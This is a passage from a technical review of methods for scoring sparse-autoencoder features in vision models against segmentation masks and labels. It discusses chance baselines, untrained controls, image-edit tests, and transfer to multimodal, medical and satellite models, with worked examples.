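Passing is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues stress. They also compared scores on units with a known correct label, mostly output units that each stand for one class. They measured how consistently a score ranks correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, with 1 as the best result. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and accuracy 0.72. They suggest that IoU and F1 lose information because they need a threshold. Cosine similarity did well here (0.87) but has a serious flaw. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the named units in a bird classifier,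 its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores gave the same results as before. (The paper's text gives 0.99 and 0.01 for this test, but the conclusion is the same.)

### When wrong labels raise the IoU

IoU passes because it falls for units that match their label well. For a poor match, it can rise when labels get worse. Let b be the number of active pixels outside the labelled region and d the number of inactive ones. By the formulas of Oikarinen and colleagues, random extra labels raise the expected IoU whenever

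b/d > IoU

The search for logical formulas follows the same rule, because adding random labels is like adding a meaningless concept with OR.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 of 1,000 pixels, and 100 pixels are labelled "curtain", 50 of them active. The IoU is 50/450, or 0.11. Labelling another 100 random pixels "curtain" adds about 39 active pixels and 61 inactive ones, so the IoU rises to about 89/511, or 0.17. This helps explain La Rosa and colleagues' finding that their search settles on unions of common colours when activations are random. With Network Dissection's strict threshold, the ratio of active to inactive pixels among those added is only about 0.005, so random labels don't raise the IoU of a unit already above the 0.04 cut-off.

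In the missing-labels test, the strict threshold can make a mask score nearly insensitive to large labelling errors when the concept is much bigger than the active region. If sky covers 10 per cent of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5 per cent, all of them sky, the IoU is 0.05. Deleting half of the sky labels lowers it only to 0.048.

### Matching a concept with several features

Klotz and colleagues tested scores for sparse features in more depth, but with labels for whole images. Their SAEs encode a single vector that summarises each photograph, so the features have no activation maps. Their results apply to mask-based scores only by analogy, with images in place of pixels.

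The labels cover the 80 object classes of COCO and 312 attributes of birds in the CUB photographs, such as bill shape and belly pattern. The SAEs have between 128 and 4,096 features and use activations from CLIP or DINOv2. A feature counts as active on an image if its value is above zero.

Because one concept may be split across several features, Klotz and colleagues match each concept with a small group of features, which they call a coalition. The coalition is active wherever at least one of its features is active. They build it with a greedy search:

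1. Take all images that carry the label as the target.
2. Find the feature that best matches the target and add it to the coalition.
3. Remove the images this feature covers from the target, then repeat step 2 with what remains.
4. Stop at three features, or earlier if another feature would not raise the coalition's F1 against the full set of labels.

To choose a feature in step 2, they recommend a version of F1 that gives precision P more weight than recall R:

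F_0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

A later feature can cover images the coalition has missed, but it can't remove images the coalition has wrongly included. Suppose 100 bird photographs have the label "striped belly".

| Feature | Labelled images covered | Other images covered | F1 | F_0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 45 of the 50 that B misses | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

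A search by F1 starts with A, whose 60 wrong images stay in the coalition, so the final F1 can't exceed 0.77. A search by F_0.5 starts with B and adds C, which gives an F1 of 0.95.

Coalitions matched the labels better than single features for all four kinds of SAE. When Klotz and colleagues allowed coalitions of up to 20 features in one test on birds, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. They suspect that the SAE has not properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

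The same search could combine activation maps. The three features in the previous section that each covered part of a bed had an F1 of at most 0.57 alone, but their combined map would have an F1 of 1. A researcher would still have to check that the features respond to beds in other photographs, since three unrelated features can also together cover one bed.

### How much a match owes to chance

The more features there are to choose from, the better the best match will be by chance alone. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 1,000 images, and each feature is active on 50 random images. The average F1 is 0.05. But the best of 128 such features will typically be active on seven of the concept's images, for an F1 of 0.14, and the best of 4,096 on nine, for an F1 of 0.18.

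Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with untrained SAEs, which keep their random starting weights. The matching score of these SAEs rose steadily with the number of features, on both datasets and for both networks. The researchers therefore subtract it from the score of a trained SAE of the same size:

adjusted match = F1 of trained SAE − F1 of untrained SAE

With this correction, a larger dictionary isn't always better. For birds and CLIP, two of the four SAE designs did best with 256 and 512 features and worse with more.

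They also used untrained SAEs to test other scores. The table compares the results for trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP.

| Score | What it measures | Result for the untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition F1 | Match with the labels | Clearly lower |
| Perturbation score (explained below) | Response to edited images | Near zero |
| MS | How alike the images that activate a feature are | Little different |
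| FMS | How well a predictor can link features to labelled attributes | Little different on birds, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images that were close together stay close | Higher |

The CKNNA result is unsurprising, since random projections often roughly preserve the distances between vectors. MS and FMS were designed for single features, and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole SAEs, as they acknowledge. The scores might still help pick out a good feature, but a high average is not evidence that the SAE learned anything. Chiaburu and colleagues found that established scores disagree with one another. These results go further and show that some of the scores hardly depend on training.

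An untrained SAE shows what the SAE's training contributed, but the activations still come from a trained network. Testing what the network's training contributed requires a network with random weights. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) summed all the channels of a late layer, kept the positions where the sum was above its mean, and drew a box around them. They counted the box as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box was at least 0.5. They compared this method with CAM, a heatmap for one class that also uses the classifier's final weights.

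| Method and network | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained | Birds, trained | Birds, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of channels, ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| Sum of channels, ViT-Base | 50.9% | 40.5% | 48.6% | 31.9% |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 26.0% |

An untrained ResNet-50 finds objects almost as often as a trained one. Cao and Wu suggest this is because backgrounds have less texture, so ReLU sets more of the background activations to zero. Exact zeros can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained network did even better with softplus, a smooth function that never reaches zero. Cao and Wu also point out that a box around the whole image is often correct on these photographs, which mostly show one prominent object.

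These tests suggest that an activation map can overlap an object well without any learning, although they use boxes rather than masks and the summed channels don't correspond to a named concept. The much larger drop for CAM shows that locating a particular class depends more on training. A mask-based study of a convolutional network should therefore report the same network's score with random weights.

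A trained SAE can also score well when some of its parts are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models but fixed either the encoder or the dictionary directions at random values, or let the directions move only slightly. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones in tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding labelled concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

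Features with fixed random dictionary directions can still be meaningful, because the encoder can learn when each one should be active. But IoU and F1 depend only on the activation map, which comes from the encoder. A feature could match lamp masks perfectly and still have a random direction, so these scores don't test whether the direction is right. That matters for suppression, which subtracts the direction from the activations.

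A random baseline should also be active about as often as the features it is compared with, because the number of active pixels affects the IoU. This is hard to achieve. The controls that Li trained with random directions had more active features per token than the ordinary SAEs in every setting.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A feature can match a concept far above chance because it responds to something that appears with the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all related to tennis, and one of them had neither a ball nor the label. To test for this, they used the image-editing model Flux2 to make the image pairs mentioned in the first section.

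For birds, the model changed one attribute, guided by a photograph of a bird with the new attribute, which produced 2,933 usable pairs. For COCO, it removed all instances of one object class, which produced 2,534 pairs. The researchers manually checked every COCO pair they kept, but reviewed only the bird pairs that an image classifier flagged. When they later checked a sample of the unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7 per cent, so about a tenth of the bird pairs may contain faulty edits.

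Their perturbation score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched coalitions respond to the edit. For each pair, a coalition scores +1 if it becomes active, −1 if it becomes inactive and 0 if it doesn't change. Averaging over pairs gives

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average for attributes that the edit adds and Δ_rem the average for those it removes. Suppose 100 edits turn plain bellies into striped ones. If the "striped" coalition becomes active in 60 pairs and inactive in 5, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "plain" coalition becomes inactive in 40 and active in 10, Δ_rem is −0.30, and the TAPAScore is 0.85. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, Δ_add is zero.

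On bird images, SAEs with a higher matching score generally had a higher TAPAScore. TopK SAEs on CLIP were an exception, as their match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features while their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the correlation between the two scores across SAEs was close to zero for coalitions and negative for single features. With CLIP, three of the four designs responded less well to the edits when the dictionary was very large, although their match with the labels did not get worse. The decline was milder with DINOv2.

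One plausible reason is that COCO objects usually appear in typical surroundings. A feature for tennis courts can match "sports ball" and remain active after the edit removes the ball. Coalitions are especially prone to this, because a single feature that responds to the surroundings keeps the whole coalition active. Klotz and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

Masks should catch some of these errors without image editing, just as they separate boats from water. If they separated a bird's upperparts from its underparts, they would also help with an example in which the features matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange underparts. But because patch tokens exchange information, a feature active on the ball's patches may still be responding to the court around it, and detecting this would require editing the image.

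The edits also changed feature coalitions matched to attributes that should have stayed the same, in about 21 per cent of cases on birds and 12 per cent on COCO. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but the rate on birds is hardly negligible. These effects could come from unselective features or from unintended changes in the edited images.

### Controls for a mask-based test

These results suggest that the usual comparison between features and masks would be more reliable if researchers chose the features and thresholds for each class on one set of images and calculated IoU or F1 on another. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for this reason. Klotz and colleagues' matching score uses the same images to select the coalition and to score it, so chance matches can raise the result. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE removes some of this increase, but held-out images would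 show directly whether a match persists.

For a chance baseline, the researcher would run the same search on an untrained SAE with the same number of features as the trained one, active on a similar share of patches. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from the network's design.

The test also needs a linear probe for comparison. Mencattini and colleagues divide a feature's F1 by the probe's. Klotz and colleagues use probes as an upper bound, and all their SAEs scored well below it on birds with CLIP. However, the probe isn't a strict limit. A single feature of a ReLU SAE is a linear classifier, so the best possible linear classifier must do at least as well on the same images, but a coalition of three features isn't linear and could do better.

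The chance baseline and the probe can be combined in one number:

(F1 of features − F1 by chance) / (F1 of probe − F1 by chance)

If the features for "lamp" score 0.45 on held-out images, the untrained SAE 0.15 and the probe 0.75, the result is (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.5. Dividing 0.45 by 0.75 would give 0.6, but that would count chance matches as success. The result should be reported for each class, because the level of chance matching differs between rare and common concepts.

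An intervention is also needed, and masks make it more informative. If a researcher edits a lamp out of a photograph, a lamp feature should become inactive where the lamp was and change little elsewhere. Like TAPAScore, this tests what the feature responds to, but it also checks where. Testing whether the network uses the feature still requires suppressing it, and the results of Korznikov and colleagues show that this test needs a control. If suppressing a feature in an SAE with random directions changes the output just as selectively, then a selective change with the trained SAE is not evidence that it found the right direction.

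## Whether the results hold for other models, images and tasks

Most of the results so far come from a few networks and from everyday photographs. Transfer to other settings can mean three things. A method transfers if researchers can run the same procedure elsewhere and its controls still work. A ranking of methods transfers if the same method scores best in different settings. A finding about networks transfers if it also holds for networks outside the original study.

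Evidence for one kind of transfer isn't evidence for the others. SPATIAL-SAE's advantage over standard SAEs held on both ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, although both datasets contain everyday photographs. Klotz and colleagues could run their tests on both birds and COCO objects. For birds, SAEs that matched the labels better generally also responded better to edited images, but this pattern didn't hold for COCO objects.

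### Foundation models and supervised networks

In 2017, Network Dissection found fewer object detectors in self-supervised networks than in networks trained with labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about much newer networks by testing people instead of counting pixels. It compared two supervised vision transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, which are networks trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. The four were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all about the size of ViT-B.

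They trained an SAE on each network's patch tokens. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three sparse features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it is active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Localizability:** click where the feature will be active in a new photograph.
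- **Semanticity:** describe the feature in a short sentence. "Plausibility" is CLIP's similarity score between the description and the most active image regions. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions.

The correct answer for a click comes from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image to find the parts a feature depends on. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

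s = 0.5 · p/p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

If 80 per cent of pixels are below the mean and the clicked pixel ranks above 90 per cent of all pixels, s is 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but by this formula random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5·p_μ, where p_μ is the share of pixels below the mean. In the example, that average is 0.35. Random clicks score lower on heatmaps with a small active area, so guessing can't explain why people did better on such features.

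The table shows the median scores.

| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Participants' confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

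All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on two of the three measures, so a feature that seems clear to people may still mislead them.

The size of the gap is uncertain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the supervised networks, which learned from class labels, because the researchers chose features that help to predict ImageNet classes.

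In an earlier comparison, the ranking of two networks depended on the baseline. Participants chose which of two images activates a unit, and they were right 83 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for a ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with example images that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0 and 53.6 per cent respectively, because they could often rule out the wrong image. The ViT-B/32 is ahead when the original scores are measured from these baselines.

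### What predicts the human scores

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the six networks that go with higher scores. The best predictor was locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. For a heatmap x with n pixels,

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √(Σx²)) / (√n − 1)

H is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if a single pixel has all the activity. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

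The other predictor was coarse-grained alignment, or how well a network's similarities between broad categories match people's judgements. For instance, people might judge a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass. On one of two datasets, coarse-grained alignment correlated with all three scores at about 0.85. Alignment on fine distinctions, such as between two butterfly species, did not correlate significantly with any of them.

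Performance on ADE20K didn't significantly predict the scores either. The correlations between a linear probe's mIoU and the three human scores were −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely unrelated. But with only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so −0.77 could reflect a real trade-off that the study was too small to confirm.

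The positive results need some caution too. Colin and colleagues report 27 correlations of this kind, and only the one between locality and plausibility (p < 0.001) would clearly remain significant after correction for that many tests. Locality and localizability also come from the same RISE heatmaps.

The study supports the older finding that training with labels produces features people understand more easily, but it doesn't show whether those features match labelled regions better. Scoring the same features against ADE20K masks would test this and show whether the features people can locate are the ones with a high IoU.

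### Patch tokens that describe the whole image

Mask scores assume that a feature describes the place where it is active. *Beyond Semantics* tests this with two crops of the same photograph, offset by one patch. Where the crops overlap, each patch has the same pixels in both, but a different position and slightly different surroundings. A feature that responds only to a patch's content should be active on the same patches in both crops.

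The researchers compare the two activation maps with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that activity has to move to turn one map into the other. The contextual dependency score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the overlapping area, averaged over the five images that activate the feature most. For CLIP B/16, the overlap is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 13·√2, or 18.4. If all of a feature's activity in one image moves by four patches, the score for that image is 4/18.4, or 0.22.

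The researchers call a feature in this network context-dependent if its score is above 0.14. 29 per cent of the network's features meet that threshold, compared with 15 and 32 per cent for two larger CLIP networks with their own thresholds. Context-dependent features are mostly active on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Earlier research found that outlier tokens tend to appear in plain background areas and carry information about the whole image. A feature for airports could therefore be active on two patches of empty sky, and comparing it with masks would make it look like a poor sky detector.

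To see how much this matters for segmentation, the researchers removed either the context-dependent or the local features and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows the mIoU on ADE20K.

| Network | All features | Without context-dependent features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| CLIP L/14 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| DINOv2, base | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
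| DeiT3, base (supervised) | 26.5 | 26.3 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP2, base | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

The pattern holds for networks trained in different ways, so it is one of the better-tested findings about networks. It is also reassuring for studies that use masks, since the features that violate their assumption contribute little to segmentation. However, in CLIP the local group is two to six times larger, so removing it takes away much more. Removing a random group of the same size would be a useful comparison.

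The context-dependent features can be useful. In the highest-resolution CLIP network, an ImageNet classifier improved from 80.7 to 82.9 per cent when the researchers removed the local features. Masks would miss much of what the remaining features represent.

A feature can have a low contextual dependency score and still depend on its surroundings. The two crops share 13 of their 14 rows and columns, so a feature that responds to a ball only when it is on a tennis court would probably activate on the same patches in both.

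### Patch tokens that describe a position

A token can also encode its position in the image. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) grouped patch vectors from many photographs into 27 clusters without using labels. They then paired each cluster with one of 27 COCO-Stuff classes to get the best overall match.

In DINOv3-Large, patches near the top of an image often fell into the cluster paired with "ceiling" and patches near the bottom into the one paired with "floor", whatever the image showed there. DINOv3-Base had the same problem, but less severely and only at the bottom. DINOv2-Large was also strongly affected, but a version of it with extra tokens for storing information about the whole image largely avoided the problem.

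Yu and colleagues measure the effect with the mutual information between position P and cluster C, divided by the entropy of the clusters:

I(P; C) / H(C)

The measure of positional effect is 0 if position reveals nothing about the cluster and 1 if it determines the cluster. Across networks, layers and types of vector, mIoU tended to be lower when the positional effect was stronger (ρ = −0.59). Yu and colleagues suspect that position partly explains why DINOv3-Large segments worse than DINOv3-Base in this test, but they can't rule out other causes. Clustering also follows the largest differences between vectors, whereas a linear probe can ignore position. The tokens may therefore contain more information about classes than the clusters reflect.

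Human labels also depend on position, which can inflate mask scores. Sky is usually at the top and people are often near the centre. Suppose sky fills half of the top quarter of a set of photographs and appears nowhere else. A feature that is active across the whole top quarter of every image has an IoU of 0.5 for "sky". Comparison with an untrained SAE might not reveal this, because the activations already contain information about position. A simple control would be to find the best fixed region for each class, use it for every image, and report its IoU next to the feature's.

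These results also show that findings may not transfer between sizes of the same network. Colin and colleagues found that DINOv3 was among the most interpretable foundation models, but they tested the Base version, where positional effects are weaker.

### Segmentation inside a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. In a common design, a vision encoder such as CLIP turns the image into patch tokens, and a small network called the adapter converts them into vectors that the language model processes together with the text. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used dense labels to measure how well each stage represents the parts of an image.

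In a study presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Wu and colleagues combined the language model Vicuna-7B with each of three encoders. They froze each finished model and trained a separate linear probe on ADE20K for the encoder's output, the adapter's output and each layer of the language model. The table shows the probes' mIoU.

| Encoder | Encoder output | Adapter output | Best language-model layer |
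|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |

The mIoU falls at the adapter and then rises again in the language model, most strongly for CLIP. The user's question can't explain this rise, because the question comes after the image and each token can take in information only from earlier tokens.

Despite the drop at the adapter, any information that the language model recovers must still be in the adapter's output, because the model receives the image only through the adapter. That information is either in a form that a linear probe can't read or spread over several patches. For CLIP, the language model's best layer even exceeds the encoder by 6.4 points. Part of that gain might come from the language model's longer vectors, which give the probe more weights. Vector length doesn't affect the comparison with the adapter, whose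 output vectors are as long as the language model's.

### Blocking attention between patches

Wu and colleagues suspected that patches with a correct label help to correct their neighbours. To test this, they chose images in which the probe confuses two classes, such as a ceiling that it partly labels "sky". They then blocked attention to all patches with one of the two labels, in every layer of the language model, so that no image patch could take in information from them. For each layer ℓ, they computed

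share of errors remaining = n_ℓ / n_0

where n_0 is the number of patches wrongly labelled "sky" at the start and n_ℓ the number still labelled "sky" at layer ℓ. If 40 ceiling patches start with the wrong label and 10 still have it at layer 20, the share is 25 per cent.

When Wu and colleagues blocked the "sky" patches, the errors disappeared faster than in the unmodified model. Blocking the "ceiling" patches left more errors, in some cases more than at the start. They found the same pattern for patches wrongly labelled "ceiling" and "grass". They conclude that correctly labelled patches pull the others towards the right class.

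The experiment is good evidence that attention between patches changes their labels, but less clear evidence for anchors. Blocked patches can't attend to themselves either, so a ceiling patch wrongly labelled "sky" must take all its new information from patches with other labels. This would tend to remove the "sky" label in any case. Blocking the "ceiling" patches also hides a large part of the room. Blocking the same number of patches from another class, such as "floor", would show whether the ceiling patches have a special role.

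The experiment also measures the probe's label rather than the model's answer. Asking the model whether the picture shows any sky, with and without the block, would test whether its answer changes too.

With one-way attention, the first patch, at the top left, can't take in information from any other patch. When Wu and colleagues trained a version of the CLIP model in which all image patches can attend to one another, accuracy at this patch rose from 62.0 to 76.3 per cent. The gap between the two models shrank over the following patches. What a token can represent in one-way models therefore depends on its place in the order, and a feature might miss objects at the top left because the patches there have too little context.

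Wu and colleagues also tested their findings on other datasets and models. The recovery in the language model also appeared with all three encoders on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, but the drop at the adapter was consistent across the datasets only for DINOv2 and SigLIP. Two other multimodal models, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL, showed both the drop and the recovery on ADE20K. All of these models use an adapter, and Wu and colleagues caution that very different designs may behave differently.

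### Medical images

Medical images are a hard test because the concepts are small and only experts can label them. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a 16,384-feature SAE on Mammo-CLIP, a network that learned from mammograms and radiology reports. The study looked at two signs of possible breast cancer, masses and suspicious calcifications, which experts had marked with boxes rather than pixel masks.

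For each sign, Nakka took the ten features with the highest average activation on images that show it. He kept the top 5 per cent of each activation map, drew boxes around the active areas and counted a box as correct if its IoU with an expert's box was at least 0.25. The table shows the mean average precision, averaged here over the ten features. "Fine-tuned" means the network received further training to detect the sign.

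| Sign | Pretrained network | Fine-tuned network | Best single feature, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Mass | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Fine-tuning improved the match on average, although the networks weren't trained on the boxes. But at six of the 20 ranks, the fine-tuned network's feature scored lower than the pretrained network's. Nakka also trained the SAE on activations from the network fine-tuned for calcifications and reused it for the other networks, which puts the pretrained network at a disadvantage.

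Based on example images, the paper describes the features as aligning well with calcifications and weakly with masses, but their measured precision is higher for masses.

As in Network Dissection, a fixed threshold limits what a feature can match. If the top 5 per cent of positions form one compact box, the IoU can reach 0.25 only if the expert's box covers at least 1.25 per cent of the image. A feature could therefore mark a smaller group of calcifications correctly and still score zero.

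Nakka also tested whether the network's predictions depend on the features. Keeping only about ten features nearly restored the classifier's original performance in several cases, and removing more than ten caused a sharp drop. However, one of the ten features for calcifications was active on a background region whether or not the image showed calcifications. Like the totals that Stevens and colleagues used, Nakka's ranking doesn't favour features specific to the sign, so a necessary control would be to remove ten equally active features that are unrelated to it.

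One finding from photographs, that several features share one bed or one dog, does seem to carry over to medical images. *Med-SegLens* (2026) trained SAEs on two networks that segment brain tumours and found several features for each type of tumour region, which differed in location, shape and size. It named the features automatically. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each feature represents a single concept. That is quicker than asking radiologists to outline regions, but it doesn't show how much of a tumour a feature covers.

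### Satellite images

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) worked with AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that assign a vector to every 10-metre square of land. They used published maps of forests, crops, water and roads as dense labels. Because the maps contain errors and partly contradict one another, the researchers merged similar classes into 20 groups.

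A feature counted as aligned with a class if its activation separated that class from other land with an AUROC of at least 0.65. Features that mark a class by being inactive there also counted. On AlphaEarth, 88 per cent of sparse features aligned with at most one of the 20 groups, while half of the original 64 dimensions aligned with 12 or more. This is not strong evidence that sparse features are more specific, because most of them aligned with no group at all, and an SAE with random, fixed dictionary directions gave a similar result.

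Some arithmetic explains why. If a feature is active on a share a of the class and a share b of other land, and its strength carries no further information, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

To count as aligned with a class, a feature needs an AUROC of at least 0.65. The share of the class it is active on must therefore be at least 30 percentage points higher than the share of other land it is active on. A feature that is active on a fifth of all cropland and nowhere else has an AUROC of only 0.60, so it doesn't qualify. In the SAEs that Benson and colleagues tested for alignment, about 16 of 1,024 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on 1.6 per cent of the land. Even if all of that lies within one class, the feature can cover 30 per cent of the class only if the class makes up no more than about 5 per cent of the land. Sparse features should therefore produce few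 alignments, whether or not they are meaningful.

Sparse features also varied more over short distances. In two of the trained SAE designs, 23 to 32 per cent of their variance was within areas 640 metres wide, compared with 9 per cent for the original dimensions. The extra variation could reflect real detail such as roads and fields, or fragmentation like that which Mencattini and colleagues found in photographs. The SAE with random directions also had it, so Benson and colleagues attribute it to sparsity. Training clearly improved only the reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, it left an eighth as much variance unexplained as random directions did.

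The random control transfers better than the rest of the method, because it reveals the same problem in tests on satellite data that Korznikov and colleagues found with language models.

Unlike vision transformers, Tessera computes each vector from the history of one square alone, so a feature active there can't be responding to the surroundings. AlphaEarth does use neighbouring squares. Comparing how well features from the two models match the same maps could help show how much context affects the scores, although the models also differ in their training.

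Little evidence shows whether rankings of methods on photographs also hold for mammograms and satellite data. Nakka tested only one SAE, and Benson and colleagues compared three general SAE designs with older methods, but not with SPATIAL-SAE or INSIGHT. A direct test would score the same methods in the same way on all three kinds of image. The rankings could well change, because a method that favours large connected areas should do better on forests than on calcifications.

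Only part of the method transfers to datasets without suitable labels. The aircraft photographs Sharma used come with a box around each aircraft but no masks for its parts. One feature seemed to represent rear landing gear, but its strongest activations were all on Boeing 737s and sometimes fell near the engine. Part masks would show how much landing gear the feature misses on other aircraft and how often it responds to engines instead.

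### Other tasks and concepts without a region

Dense labels can also be quantities, such as each pixel's distance from the camera in the NYU depth dataset. *Beyond Semantics* repeated its removal test on depth prediction and found the same pattern as for segmentation. In CLIP B/16, the prediction error rose from 0.884 to 0.948 without the local features and fell to 0.862 without the context-dependent ones. The drop in error is hard to interpret because the probe also received the network's summary of the whole image, which the researchers left unchanged.

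Style, number and relations are harder to label by pixel, because no set of pixels belongs to them alone. A style such as "watercolour" could have a mask that covers the whole picture, as scene labels do in Network Dissection. But a feature that is active on exactly two of 256 patches in every watercolour, and on none in any other picture, would detect watercolours perfectly and still have an IoU of only 2/256, or 0.008, with that mask. Labels for whole images are better here, because the location of the activity is irrelevant.

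Human tests also differ in which features they suit. A feature for black-and-white photographs would probably do badly in the clicking task of Colin and colleagues, because every part of the picture is equally black-and-white. People could easily describe the feature in words, so written descriptions suit such features better than clicks.

Masks can be misleading when a feature depends on the number of objects. A feature that is active on chairs only when a room contains exactly three would have perfect precision and low recall against chair masks, as would an arbitrary fragment of a chair feature. COCO outlines each chair separately, so a researcher could sort the images by the number of chairs and check whether the feature's activity depends on that number.

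Testing whether a feature represents a relation requires images in which the objects stay the same and only their arrangement changes. A photograph of a person riding a bicycle and one of a person standing beside it have the same two labels, and a feature for "riding" could be active on the person, the bicycle or both. In rendered scenes like those of Arras and colleagues, software can move one object and update the masks automatically. If a feature becomes active when a cube moves from beside a sphere to behind it, and this happens for objects of any colour or shape, the feature probably represents the relation. The masks would show which of the two objects it is active on, but not that the relation activates it.
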